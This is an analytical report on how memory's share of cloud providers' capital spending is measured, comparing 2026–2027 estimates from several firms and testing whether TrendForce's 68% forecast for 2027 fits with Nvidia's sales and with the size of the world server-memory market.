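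High prices in 2027 are also less certain because the shortage is small. HBM and server modules account for about half of all DRAM bits, so if buyers of those products cut their orders by 4%, total demand would fall by about 2%, enough to close the gap that TrendForce estimated for 2026. Cloud providers could cut orders that much by using up stocks for a few months or installing smaller modules. The gap may be wider in 2027, but TrendForce did not say by how much.

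A shortage of cash could force such a cut. TrendForce said in July that some cloud providers already had negative free cash flow, and called the effect of high memory prices on their spending plans a key uncertainty for 2027. On 21 November Elon Musk warned that delays in starting data centres could leave the AI industry needing hundreds of billions of dollars in extra working capital. Three days earlier, Kim Yong-gwan, who heads management strategy at Samsung's chip division, had played down the risk from smaller companies that rent out AI computing, estimating that they make up about 8% of the market.

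Although 8% is a small share of the market, it is large compared with a shortage of 1–2%. If funding problems made those companies cut their demand by a quarter, that alone could offset a 2% shortage, provided they also account for about 8% of DRAM purchases. North American cloud providers would probably take the memory, as they took the DRAM that Chinese providers gave up. A sharp fall in DRAM prices in 2027 is unlikely as long as they keep taking what other buyers give up. If they stop, DRAM could follow flash into surplus well before the new factories open.

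## How is memory's share of capital spending measured?

Memory's share is spending on DRAM and NAND flash divided by capital spending. Published estimates for 2026 range from 30% to 47%, partly because neither figure in that calculation has a standard definition. The most important choice is how to count high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which cloud providers usually buy as part of an AI chip whose price covers much more than memory.

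### Three shares for one server

Server DRAM and SSDs are fairly easy to count. A cloud provider buys them from a memory maker, or from a server maker that passes on the cost, so there is an invoice with a price for the memory. HBM is harder to count because the provider gets no separate price for it.

Suppose a provider buys one AI server for $500,000. All the figures in this example are invented.

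| Part of the server | Price to the provider |
|---|---|
| Eight AI chips at $40,000 each | $320,000 |
| Server DRAM | $60,000 |
| SSDs | $20,000 |
| Everything else | $100,000 |

Each AI chip costs its maker $8,000 in components, including $5,000 for HBM, and sells for five times that cost.

Without HBM, the provider has spent $80,000 on memory, or 16% of the server's price. Counting HBM at the memory maker's price adds $40,000 (eight times $5,000), which brings memory to $120,000, or 24%. Including HBM's part of the chip maker's markup raises the HBM amount to $200,000 and total memory to $280,000, or 56%.

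The 16% is the share of the provider's spending that goes to memory bought as a separate item. The 24% is the share that memory makers receive, which is probably what most readers understand by memory's share. The 56% is harder to defend because it spreads the chip's markup evenly over the components, when much of that markup pays for design and software. But an analyst could easily arrive at it by applying HBM's percentage of a chip's component cost to the chip's selling price.

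HBM's share of component cost in this example is realistic. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that HBM rose from 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The estimate covers chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. The 63% could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if all the component costs were at the extremes of their likely ranges. Newer chips also contain more HBM. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB, about twice as much as the H200, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*.

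That 63% is a share of what the chips cost to make. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* explains that this cost excludes networking, main processors, storage, cooling, power equipment, buildings and land. Epoch AI's figures imply that the four designers' chips contained about $32 billion of HBM in 2025. That is about 7% of the $465 billion that the nine cloud providers spent that year, and other companies bought some of the chips.

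#### When HBM becomes more expensive

Higher HBM prices don't always raise memory's share. If the price of the HBM in each chip doubles to $10,000 and the chip maker adds only that $5,000 increase to its own price, the server costs $540,000. Memory's share, measured at the memory makers' prices, rises from 24% to 30%. If the chip maker instead keeps charging five times its component cost, each chip sells for $65,000 and the server costs $700,000. Memory's share then falls to 23%, although the memory makers earn $40,000 more per server.

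Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, so they pay less in chip makers' markups. The same HBM would therefore make up a larger share of a lower total cost.

The low-power DRAM beside the main processors in Nvidia's racks raises a similar problem, because Nvidia buys that too. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) describes chip makers and cloud providers competing for the same DRAM. SemiAnalysis, where Chiam and colleagues work, says Nvidia pays much less for DRAM than cloud providers do, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory will consume 30% of hyperscaler AI data center spending this year* (2026). In April, SemiAnalysis expected the open-market price of low-power DRAM to pass $10 per gigabyte within the quarter. At $10, the 54 TB in a fully equipped Vera Rubin rack would cost $540,000. An analyst who used that price would overstate what Nvidia paid memory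 makers.

### What counts as capital spending?

Servers make up only about 60% of the estimated $38 billion cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre, according to Deloitte, which takes the percentage from Epoch AI. In the title of Epoch AI's analysis, the percentage is a share of the total cost of ownership, which normally includes running costs such as electricity, so it is a rough guide to servers' share of construction costs.

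If the $500,000 server is 60% of what the provider spends, the total including the site is about $833,000, and all three shares fall.

| How HBM is counted | Share of the server's price | Share of server and site |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 16% | 10% |
| At the memory maker's price | 24% | 14% |
| With the chip maker's markup | 56% | 34% |

A provider that rents the building may have a share closer to the first column. Under the accounting that Microsoft (2026) described to investors in April, the full value of a finance lease counts as capital spending in the quarter the lease begins. An operating lease, which is closer to ordinary rent, does not count as capital spending.

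In April, Microsoft expected to spend roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. In July, it lowered its forecast for the same calendar year to about $175 billion without changing its investment plans. It had decided that its data centres would last 25 years instead of 15, so more of its future leases would count as operating leases, which the forecast excludes. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years, but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25.

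If memory were 47% of the $190 billion, it would cost about $89 billion, which is 51% of $175 billion. Memory's share of Microsoft's capital spending would have risen four percentage points without the company buying any more memory.

Meta counts only lease repayments as capital spending, so a $1.5 billion lease over 15 years would add around $100 million a year to its total, while the same lease would add $1.5 billion to Microsoft's in one quarter.

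#### Rented computing

Cloud providers also rent data centres with the servers already installed from companies such as CoreWeave. The company that buys those servers records the memory in its own capital spending. The provider may record its payments as a lease or as a running cost, depending on the contract. At least some of Microsoft's rented capacity seems to count as capital spending. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*, reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said late deliveries of capacity from other companies had affected its third-quarter figure.

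Some analysts start from memory makers' revenue and estimate how much of it came from cloud customers. They will overstate memory's share if they include memory bought by CoreWeave but divide by the capital spending of Microsoft and its peers. Other analysts multiply the number of servers by the memory in each and the price of that memory. They avoid this problem, but they have to guess each provider's server configurations and negotiated prices.

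Splitting capital spending by the useful life of the assets gives another check on memory's share. Microsoft said about two-thirds of its capital spending in each of the first two quarters of 2026 went to short-lived assets, mainly GPUs and CPUs. Memory belongs in that group, since buildings contain hardly any.

### How stockpiles and prepayments move the share

Suppose a provider plans to spend $100 billion a year, including $30 billion on memory it installs that year. In the first year, it fears a shortage and buys another $10 billion of memory to store. If the stored memory counts as capital spending, memory's share that year is $40 billion out of $110 billion, or 36%. In the second year, the provider installs the stored memory and buys only $20 billion more, so the share falls to $20 billion out of $90 billion, or 22%. Memory made up 30% of the equipment installed in each year.

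Prepayments can do the same thing before the memory is even made. They distort the share most when memory spending and total capital spending count them differently, for example when memory spending includes deposits but the companies' reported capital spending doesn't.

The gap between payment and delivery can be billions of dollars in an ordinary quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Microsoft reported $31.9 billion of capital spending, including $4.7 billion of finance leases. The remaining $27.2 billion was for goods it had received, but it paid $30.9 billion in cash for property and equipment, $3.7 billion more. In the next quarter, the difference was about $400 million.

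### Published estimates of memory's share

| | Date | 2026 | 2027 | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 3 April 2026 | about 30% | 36% | "hyperscalers" |
| MUFG | May 2026 | about a third | – | "hyperscalers" |
| CLSA | unclear | 35% | 48% | unclear |
| TrendForce | 25 August 2026 | 47% | 68% | probably its usual nine |

Hyperscalers are the companies with the largest cloud data centres. The term often means Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, but the list varies. Which companies are included probably matters little here, because the four Chinese companies in TrendForce's group account for about a tenth of its spending. Even if memory's share were 20 percentage points higher at those companies than at the American ones, the group's average would be only about two points above the American average.

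#### SemiAnalysis

SemiAnalysis estimated that memory took about 8% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2023 and 2024 and would take 30% in 2026. Its April post said only that the share would be higher in 2027. The 36% figure comes from Deloitte, which cites SemiAnalysis. Deloitte describes the figures as shares of "data center investments", and the Tom's Hardware headline refers to AI data centre spending. SemiAnalysis's post refers to total hyperscaler spending, which also includes items such as Amazon's warehouse robots. Dividing the same memory spending by data centre spending alone would give a higher share.

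SemiAnalysis probably counts HBM at close to the memory makers' price, or leaves it out, because a large markup would not fit within its 8%. The cloud providers spent perhaps $250 billion in 2024, so 8% would be about $20 billion. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the AI chips made that year contained about $12 billion of HBM. If the cloud providers bought only half of those chips, a markup of a little over three times would leave nothing in the $20 billion for ordinary DRAM or SSDs.

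Its estimate for 2026 is harder to reconcile with Deloitte's finding that memory makes up about a quarter of the component cost of a high-end AI server rack. If racks are 60% of a data centre's cost, the memory in them would be only 15% of the total. To reach 30%, the providers would have to spend much more on memory elsewhere, such as in ordinary servers, storage machines and stockpiles. Deloitte's figure may also exclude the HBM inside the GPUs, which would explain part of the gap.

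SemiAnalysis forecasts two percentages that are easy to confuse, memory's share of the cost of an Nvidia system and memory's share of hyperscalers' capital spending (Castellano, 2026, *SemiAnalysis Is Right About Memory. AI Economics Will Decide the Winners*).

#### MUFG and CLSA

The Japanese bank MUFG gives its figure in *Chart of the Day* (2026), in a list of reasons for the memory shortage. MUFG does not define the share, so the figure is useful mainly as evidence that estimates of around 30% were common that spring.

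The brokerage CLSA reportedly expects memory's share to be 35% in 2026 and 48% in 2027. Without CLSA's definition of that share, it is unclear whether CLSA disagrees with TrendForce about the market or is measuring something else.

CLSA's head of Korea research, Sanjeev Rana, explained in June why providers might accept such a large share. Phone and PC makers can install less memory when it gets expensive, Rana argued, but doing so in an AI system would badly hurt its performance. In *Samsung Electronics, SK hynix to benefit further from AI memory bottleneck*, a Korea Times report, Lee (2026) also quotes Rana as saying that memory now brings in 52% of the chip industry's revenue, up from 28% ten years ago. That figure is a share of chip revenue rather than capital spending, so it doesn't depend on whether buildings or leases are counted.

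Rana's argument conflicts with TrendForce's suggestion that providers could respond to high prices by using less memory per system. Both may be partly right. Nvidia has already reduced the low-power DRAM in its racks because of the shortage, but a provider that cuts HBM gives up speed as well as capacity.

#### TrendForce

TrendForce must include HBM in its measure, because it names higher HBM prices as a main reason for the increase to 68%. But it doesn't say whose price it uses for HBM, and that choice changed the invented server's share from 24% to 56%.

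#### How much do the dates explain?

TrendForce published its forecast almost five months after SemiAnalysis, and memory prices rose sharply in between. In April, SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to more than double in 2026. TrendForce's August figures implied that the price of server DRAM would average about three times its late-2025 level over the year.

Suppose the 30% figure was based on memory prices at twice their earlier level. Of every $100 in capital spending, the providers would spend $30 on memory and $70 on everything else. If prices rose to three times their earlier level, the $30 would become $45 and the total $115, so memory's share would be 39%. This is a generous estimate of the effect, since HBM prices hardly changed in 2026 and SemiAnalysis expected DRAM prices to more than double. Newer prices could therefore explain about half of the 17-point gap between the two firms.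 The rest must come from different definitions or assumptions about quantity.

The gap widens to 32 points in 2027. If capital spending grows 50% that year, as TrendForce forecasts, memory spending would grow 80% using SemiAnalysis's shares, about 106% using CLSA's and about 117% using TrendForce's. CLSA and TrendForce thus roughly agree on how fast memory spending will grow, and most of the difference between their shares already exists in 2026. A difference in definition could easily produce that pattern. SemiAnalysis expects much slower growth, perhaps because it made its forecast before memory makers and their customers had made much progress on the 2027 HBM contracts.

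### What the companies disclose

No company here reports its total spending on memory. Microsoft and Meta have instead disclosed how much rising component prices added to their spending plans.

Microsoft said in April that its $190 billion capital spending outlook included about $25 billion from higher component prices, or 13% of the total. It also expected spending to rise from $31.9 billion in the first quarter to more than $40 billion in the second, and attributed about $5 billion of the increase to component prices. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that separating the price effect should help them judge how much equipment the company was buying.

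Meta raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by $10 billion that month, to $125–145 billion. Meta (2026) attributed the increase mainly to higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, to extra data centre costs. Component prices therefore account for between $5 billion and $10 billion of it. This figure isn't directly comparable with Microsoft's, because Meta's is a change from its January plan, which may already have allowed for some price rises, and Microsoft did not say which earlier prices it was comparing with.

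"Components" can also mean more than memory. Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026) attributes Microsoft's $25 billion to higher memory and chip costs. If Microsoft counts a GPU as a component, the $25 billion includes any increase in Nvidia's prices. SemiAnalysis expected the price of Nvidia's B200 chip to rise by up to 20% during 2026, largely because of memory.

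#### Why $25 billion isn't Microsoft's memory bill

The cost of a price rise is only the extra money a buyer pays. If a memory module goes from $100 to $300, the rise costs $200, but the buyer spends $300 on memory. For a fixed quantity:

**total spending = extra cost × new price ÷ (new price − old price)**

If the whole $25 billion came from memory, Microsoft's total would depend on how much the average price had risen.

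| New price compared with old | Total memory spending | Share of $190 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | $75 billion | 39% |
| 2 times | $50 billion | 26% |
| 3 times | $37.5 billion | 20% |

A larger price rise implies a smaller total, because less memory is needed to add the same $25 billion in costs. The true total could be higher than these figures suggest if Microsoft measured the rise from prices that had already gone up, since the $25 billion would then leave out the earlier increase. It would be lower if other components accounted for part of the $25 billion.

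HBM adds to total memory spending but contributes almost nothing to the $25 billion, because its price was flat in 2026. Suppose Microsoft's server DRAM and SSDs tripled in price and cost $37.5 billion in all, and the HBM in its AI chips cost another $15 billion, an invented figure. Memory would then total $52.5 billion, or 28% of the outlook, which is close to SemiAnalysis's estimate. The HBM would have to cost more than $50 billion for memory to reach TrendForce's 47%, or about $89 billion.

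## Do the forecast's figures fit together?

The figures in TrendForce's August forecast fit together badly. If memory accounts for 68% of cloud capital spending in 2027, the nine cloud providers will spend about 9% less on everything else than in 2026, in a period when Nvidia expects its revenue to grow about 75%. They would also spend more on memory than all the memory in the world's new servers is likely to cost. The forecast growth in memory spending is more plausible than the forecast amount. TrendForce did not make any of the calculations below.

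### What is left for everything else

The simplest test needs no dollar figures. Set the nine providers' capital spending in 2025 at 100, then apply TrendForce's growth rates and shares.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | Change in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 100 | 198 | 297 | +50% |
| Memory | – | 93 | 202 | +117% |
| Everything else | – | 105 | 95 | −9% |

Everything else includes main processors, networking, power equipment, cooling, buildings and the AI chips without their memory. TrendForce gave no memory share for 2025, but spending on everything else can't have been more than 100. If memory took 10% of the total that year, spending on everything else grew only 17% in 2026. In the August forecast, it shrinks after that.

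TrendForce's other forecasts for 2027 are for expansion. It expects AI server shipments to grow almost 36%. If the nine providers' purchases of AI servers grew at that rate, they would have a third less to spend per server on everything other than memory. In early August, TrendForce expected the providers' 2027 investment to spread beyond GPUs to upgrades across AI servers. It also expected shipments of TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, to keep growing rapidly.

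#### Nvidia's sales

Nvidia's results are a good check because its chips are probably the largest single item in cloud capital spending outside memory. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, up 103% from a year earlier, including $107.6 billion from data centre products. It expects $130 billion for the next quarter, plus or minus 3%, and even the low end is above the $125 billion analysts had forecast, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*.

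Nvidia's financial year ends in late January, so fiscal 2027 is close to calendar 2026. Adding the $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion that Nvidia (2026) reported for the first two quarters brings fiscal 2027 revenue to about $424 billion. In November, Nvidia raised its growth outlook for fiscal 2028 from 70% to roughly 75% (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Its finance chief, Colette Kress, repeated the 75% figure on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026). That growth would take fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion.

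Companies can be too hopeful about their own sales, but Nvidia has substantial support for this outlook. It had $390 billion of supply commitments at the end of October. In August, Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of fiscal 2028, according to CFO Dive. Nvidia could therefore lose some demand and still reach its forecast.

Some of this money comes from buyers other than the nine providers. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, puts sales to hyperscalers at $60.1 billion in the third quarter, or 52% of all revenue. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industry and other businesses were $47.5 billion, up 195% in a year. Hyperscalers' purchases must therefore have grown about 71%, and their share of Nvidia's revenue fell by about ten percentage points.

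If hyperscalers account for 52% of Nvidia's revenue throughout fiscal 2027 and their share falls another ten points to 42% in fiscal 2028, they would spend about $220 billion and $311 billion on Nvidia products in those years. Some of that pays for memory, which TrendForce may already have counted. Subtracting Nvidia's full cost of making the products removes all of the memory and much else. Nvidia's gross margin, the percentage of revenue left after those costs, is about 74% for fiscal 2027. Nvidia forecast in August that it would be 72.5% for fiscal 2028, according to Morningstar's *Nvidia earns upgrade as AI buildouts accelerate*.

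| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending in the August forecast | $921 billion | $1,381 billion |
| Memory | $433 billion | $939 billion |
| Nvidia products, minus all production costs | $163 billion | $226 billion |
| Left for everything else | $325 billion | $216 billion |

The last row has to cover land, buildings, power, cooling, main processors, other companies' network equipment, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It falls by a third, and would fall by half if hyperscalers still accounted for 52% of Nvidia's revenue.

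Nvidia's hyperscale category may not match the nine providers exactly. For example, Nvidia's fourth-quarter outlook assumes no sales of data centre computing products to China, so the four Chinese companies must spend much of their money on other chips. The money for those chips also has to come out of the last row, which leaves slightly less for everything else in that row.

Memory's 47% share for 2026 is also hard to reconcile with how providers divide their spending. If two-thirds of the nine providers' capital spending went to short-lived assets such as servers, as at Microsoft, they would spend $614 billion on them in 2026. Memory would take $433 billion and Nvidia's products, excluding their production costs, another $163 billion. That would leave $18 billion for all main processors, network switches, TPUs and other AI chips. Other providers may well spend a larger proportion on equipment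 than Microsoft, but Alphabet does not.

Morningstar attributes Nvidia's lower expected margin to the sharp rise in memory prices. The fall is small, so Nvidia must expect to charge customers for most of the increase. At a margin of 72.5%, Nvidia charges about $2.60 on top of each extra dollar of memory cost, which goes to other costs and profit. More expensive HBM therefore tends to raise providers' spending on everything else too, unless they buy fewer chips.

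### Could memory spending more than double?

Memory spending would have to grow 2.17-fold, from 93 to 202. TrendForce expects the combined bit supply of server DRAM and HBM to rise 27% in 2027. If the nine providers' purchases of all memory grew by the same 27%, the average price they pay per bit would have to rise about 71% (2.17 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.71).

Only the expected price rise for HBM, 70–140%, reaches 71%. Server DRAM's average price would be about 38% higher in 2027, including carry-over from 2026, if prices rise each quarter as TrendForce has since forecast. Enterprise SSDs would cost about 20% more on average if they stayed at the year-end price in the August forecast.

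But the quantities will grow at different rates. TrendForce expects HBM to rise from 9% of all DRAM bits to 13%. Assuming total DRAM output grows 20%, HBM bits grow about 73%, so server modules grow only 17% if the two combined grow 27%. For SSDs, the table uses TrendForce's forecast for all NAND flash.

| | Growth in bits | Rise in average price | Spending compared with 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 73% | 70–140% | 2.9–4.2 times |
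| Server DRAM | 17% | 38% | 1.6 times |
| Enterprise SSDs | 25–30% | 20% | 1.5–1.6 times |

The total now depends on HBM's share of 2026 memory spending. For the total to reach 2.17, that share would have to be about 30% at the middle of TrendForce's HBM price range, 23% at the top and 43% at the bottom.

HBM's actual share of memory spending is probably much smaller. In 2026, server modules contain nearly five times as many bits as HBM, and after the steep rise in server DRAM prices, a bit of HBM costs no more on average than a bit of server DRAM. HBM would then account for around 15% of spending on the two, and a tenth to an eighth once SSDs are included. If its share is an eighth, total memory spending grows about 1.8-fold.

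The nine providers could make up the difference by increasing their share of the supply by about a fifth, for example from 60% to 72%. That is possible, since memory makers have been favouring their largest server customers, and banks, universities and smaller companies are less able to insist on delivery. However, Nvidia's fastest-growing customers are AI companies outside the hyperscale group, and they also need memory. Growth of 2.17-fold is at the high end of what TrendForce's price and supply forecasts allow.

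### Is there that much memory to buy?

Using the rounder $1.3 trillion that TrendForce gave for capital spending in early August lowers the 2027 memory bill from $939 billion to about $880 billion, so the choice of total makes little difference. The next table compares the August forecast's memory bills for both years with forecasts of all memory makers' revenue from all customers.

| Forecast of world memory revenue | 2026 | Nine providers' part | 2027 | Nine providers' part |
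|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, May | $889 billion | 49% | $1,283 billion | 73% |
| Gartner, August | $837 billion | 52% | $1,076 billion | 87% |
| TrendForce, November | about $1,007 billion | 43% | $1,572 billion | 60% |

If the August forecast is compared with TrendForce's May revenue figures, buyers other than the cloud providers would together spend a quarter less on memory in 2027 than in 2026, despite higher average prices. With the November figures, they would spend 10% more. The fairest comparison would be with TrendForce's revenue forecast as it stood in August, which could have been higher than November's, since November's was a cut. But world memory revenue would have to reach about $2.2 trillion to keep the providers' share at 43%.

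If the nine providers account for the same share of memory makers' revenue each year, their memory spending grows as fast as that revenue. TrendForce forecast in May that memory makers' revenue would grow about 44% in 2027, slightly less than the 50% it later forecast for capital spending. Memory's share of capital spending would then fall from 47% to 45%. The entire increase to 68% therefore has to come from the nine providers taking memory that other buyers would otherwise have had, or from the price of their memory rising much faster than the price everyone else pays.

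#### All the memory in servers

Phones, PCs and cars use a large part of the world's memory, so a stricter comparison leaves them out. HBM and server modules make up 51% of DRAM bits in 2026 and, with the assumptions above, about 54% in 2027. In the second quarter of 2026, enterprise SSD revenue equaled about 55% of the largest flash brands' sales. Applying these percentages to the November revenue figures gives a rough value for all memory sold for servers.

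| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM and server modules | $348 billion | $622 billion |
| Enterprise SSDs | $179 billion | $231 billion |
| All server memory | $527 billion | $853 billion |
| Nine providers' memory in the August forecast | $433 billion | $939 billion |

The nine providers would buy 82% of the world's server memory in 2026 and 110% in 2027.

The calculation values each bit at the average DRAM price. HBM will probably cost more than that under the 2027 contracts, which could add tens of billions of dollars to the total, and the low-power DRAM in Nvidia's racks would add more. Even if the true total for 2027 were $1 trillion, the nine companies would have to account for 94% of it. That share is not believable, and even 82% in 2026 looks high, because companies outside the hyperscale group provide 44% of Nvidia's data centre revenue and every AI chip they buy contains HBM.

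#### Comparison with server sales

TrendForce expects AI servers to be worth nearly $920 billion in 2027, about 81% of the value of all servers, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估2027年CSP资本支出总额破1.5万亿美元* (2026). All servers would therefore be worth about $1.14 trillion. The nine providers' memory alone would cost slightly more than all the AI servers in the world, and 83% as much as all servers.

That leaves too little for the processors. If its mix of business stays the same, Nvidia would sell about $690 billion of data centre products in fiscal 2028, or $500 billion after subtracting all production costs. Adding that $500 billion to the $939 billion of memory gives about $1.44 trillion, $300 billion more than the total for all servers. Some of the memory goes into separate storage machines and some of Nvidia's revenue comes from network equipment, but those amounts would have to be very large to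 account for the difference.

Figures from IDC, another market research firm, give no sign that TrendForce has undercounted servers. IDC's *Servers Market Insights* puts server revenue at $453.5 billion in 2025 and forecasts average growth of 28.4% a year, to $1.58 trillion in 2030. At a constant rate, revenue would be about $750 billion in 2027. IDC expects faster growth before 2027 than after, so its own figure for that year is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher to include $939 billion of memory at nine companies.

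Gartner's chip forecasts support the same conclusion. Gartner expects AI data centres to account for 36.5% of all semiconductor revenue in 2026, or about $568 billion across memory, GPUs and all other chips, and more than 53% by 2030. Even if the share reached 53% as early as 2027, AI data centres would buy about $1.03 trillion of chips that year. The nine providers' memory spending would equal nine-tenths of that, although some of their memory goes into ordinary servers that Gartner may not count. Gartner also expects revenue from chips other than memory to grow 20% in 2027, which is hard to reconcile with the largest buyers cutting spending on everything but memory.

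### What could explain the mismatch?

TrendForce may have divided memory purchases by capital spending without meaning that all the memory is part of that spending. "Account for" suggests a true share, but press releases often use such phrases loosely. If the memory figure included server memory bought by other companies, the resulting share could be much too high. Dividing all of the world's server memory by the nine providers' capital spending gives 57% in 2026 and 62% in 2027. The 2027 result is near TrendForce's figure, but the 2026 result is too high to match, so this would explain the size of the share better than its steep rise.

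TrendForce may also have counted HBM with the chip maker's markup included. If HBM is 63% of an AI chip's component cost, as Epoch AI estimates, the markup on HBM in hyperscalers' purchases from Nvidia would be about $100 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027. Without that markup, memory's share would be about 36% in 2026, close to CLSA's 35%, and 58% in 2027. Spending on everything else would then be roughly flat instead of falling. The markup probably best explains why TrendForce's 2026 figure is so far above its rivals', but $797 billion of memory in 2027 would still be 93% of all server memory.

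Stockpiling helps reconcile the figures only if the stored memory stays outside reported capital spending. Otherwise it leaves less money for everything else, just as memory that goes straight into a server does. For spending on everything else to keep pace with AI server shipments, about $220 billion of the 2027 memory bill, nearly a quarter, would have to be outside reported capital spending. The providers would also need to find chips to store in a year when TrendForce expects DRAM to be scarce.

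Prepayments avoid that difficulty, because a provider can pay in 2027 for memory that a maker will produce in 2028 or later. The maker normally records the money as revenue only when it delivers, so prepayments could raise the providers' spending above their share of memory makers' revenue. If the nine kept a 43% share of the November revenue forecast, they would buy $676 billion of memory in 2027 and have to prepay another $263 billion. In October, TrendForce cited prepayments as one reason for raising its capital spending forecast. In August, though, it attributed the increase to 68% to contract prices and bit supply, neither of which involves paying early.

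Memory bought separately from servers could explain part of the mismatch with server sales. A cloud provider may buy modules and drives from memory makers and supply them to the company that assembles its servers. If the assembler's price excludes those parts, TrendForce's $1.14 trillion figure for server sales may exclude them too. But the provider then has to pay for the servers on top of the memory. If the nine providers buy half of the world's servers by value, for $568 billion, and $150 billion of their memory comes inside AI chips, the other $789 billion of memory would bring their spending on servers and memory to $1,357 billion. That would leave $24 billion of their $1,381 billion in capital spending for buildings, land and power equipment.

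The remainder most likely falls because the forecast of total spending lagged behind memory prices. The August forecast came from TrendForce's memory research, while the October revision came from its research on AI servers. The memory analysts could have multiplied expected purchases by the newest prices, then divided by a capital spending forecast that didn't yet allow for those prices. During August, TrendForce had raised its growth forecast for 2026 from about 90% to 98% but still expected about 50% for 2027. It also warned in the release that providers might have to increase their spending further to get the AI chips they wanted, which suggests that it did not regard the total as final.

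The nine providers would have to spend about $1.6 trillion in 2027 for their spending on everything except memory to grow 36%, in line with AI server shipments. Memory's share would then be 59%. But a larger total would not increase the world's supply of memory, so the comparison with that supply would not change.

### Recalculating with the later revisions

TrendForce may not have updated the 68% share after its October and November revisions. The October revision put capital spending at $957 billion in 2026 and $1,531 billion in 2027. Applying the old share to the new totals therefore tests the 68% figure, and the result is not a TrendForce forecast.

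The rows below show several ways of combining the figures. World memory revenue is the November forecast throughout.

| Assumption for 2027 | Memory spending | Memory's share | Change in everything else | Part of world memory revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August forecast unchanged | $939 billion | 68% | −9% | 60% |
| October capital spending, memory at 47% and then 68% | $1,041 billion | 68% | −3% | 66% |
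| October capital spending, August memory bills | $939 billion | 61% | +13% | 60% |
| October capital spending, memory starts at 47% and grows 1.8-fold | $810 billion | 53% | +42% | 52% |
| October capital spending, memory starts at 47% and grows with world revenue | $702 billion | 46% | +63% | 45% |

Keeping the 68% means a smaller fall in spending on everything else, but it makes the memory figures harder to believe. Memory spending would have to rise to 2.3 times its previous level. With 27% more bits, that means the average price per bit would rise 82%. The nine cloud companies would spend over $1 trillion on memory, two-thirds of all memory spending worldwide.

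If the memory bills stay at their August level, memory's 2027 share falls to 61%. This row is consistent with TrendForce's total simply being out of date. Spending on everything except memory now grows, though still far more slowly than Nvidia's expected sales. The memory bill should probably be lower by now, since IT之家 reported in November that some cloud providers had cut their orders.

In the last two rows, everything else grows 42% and 63%, much closer to Nvidia's 75% and to the over 90% growth TrendForce expects in the value of AI servers, including their memory. Memory's share in those rows is 46–53%, so most or all of the forecast increase from 47% disappears.

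The calculations in both rows also assume that memory's share in 2026 is 47%. If it were 35%, as CLSA estimates, 1.8-fold growth in memory spending would raise the share to only 39% in 2027.

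## How much more computing will the money buy?

The world's AI computing capacity will probably more than double in 2026, even after allowing for higher memory prices. In August, TrendForce expected AI server shipments to rise nearly 31% in 2026 while the nine cloud providers' capital spending rose 98%. The gap comes from higher prices, more powerful servers, and spending on buildings and power equipment.

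### Separating price from quantity

TrendForce has raised its spending forecast much more than its shipment forecast. In October 2025, TrendForce's *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025) forecast that AI server shipments would grow by more than 20% in 2026. That month, TrendForce also forecast 24% growth in capital spending. A year later, its forecasts were 32% for shipments and 106% for spending.

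The gap is similar across all servers, including ordinary ones. IDC expects server revenue to grow 54% in 2026 and shipments only about 12%, which implies that the average server will cost about 38% more. IDC attributes most of the revenue growth to better-equipped servers and more expensive components, but doesn't say how much each contributes. For 2027, it forecasts server revenue of $1.02 trillion, well above the $750 billion estimated earlier from its five-year average growth rate. The memory bill implied by the August forecast would still equal 92% of the higher figure.

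Servers differ in how many AI chips they hold and how fast those chips are, so the number of servers is a poor measure of computing capacity. Many AI servers have eight AI chips, while Nvidia's current racks have 72. In August, TrendForce reported noticeably stronger demand for these racks. Newer chips are also faster. In Epoch AI's data, an Nvidia H100 costs about $25,000 and a newer B300 about $43,000, but the B300 can do 2.5 times as many operations per second. A provider that buys 1,000 B300s instead of 1,000 H100s therefore spends 72% more but pays about a third less for each unit of computing.

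Buildings and power equipment add to spending without adding servers. American cloud companies spent $121 billion in the third quarter of 2025, about 40% of it on data centres and networking, according to TechInsights' *Hyperscaler Quarterly Earnings Takeaways Q3 2025* (2025). A data hall built in 2026 may not receive its servers until 2027, so some of this spending comes a year before the computing it supports.

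Microsoft's estimate that higher component prices account for $25 billion of its planned $190 billion allows a rough split, because it makes the total 1.15 times what it would otherwise have been. If the same was true of all nine providers, the 98% growth in the August forecast divides into:

**1.31 (more AI servers) × 1.15 (component prices) × 1.31 (everything else) ≈ 1.98**

"Everything else" covers better servers, buildings and power equipment. Without the price rises, spending would have grown about 72%.

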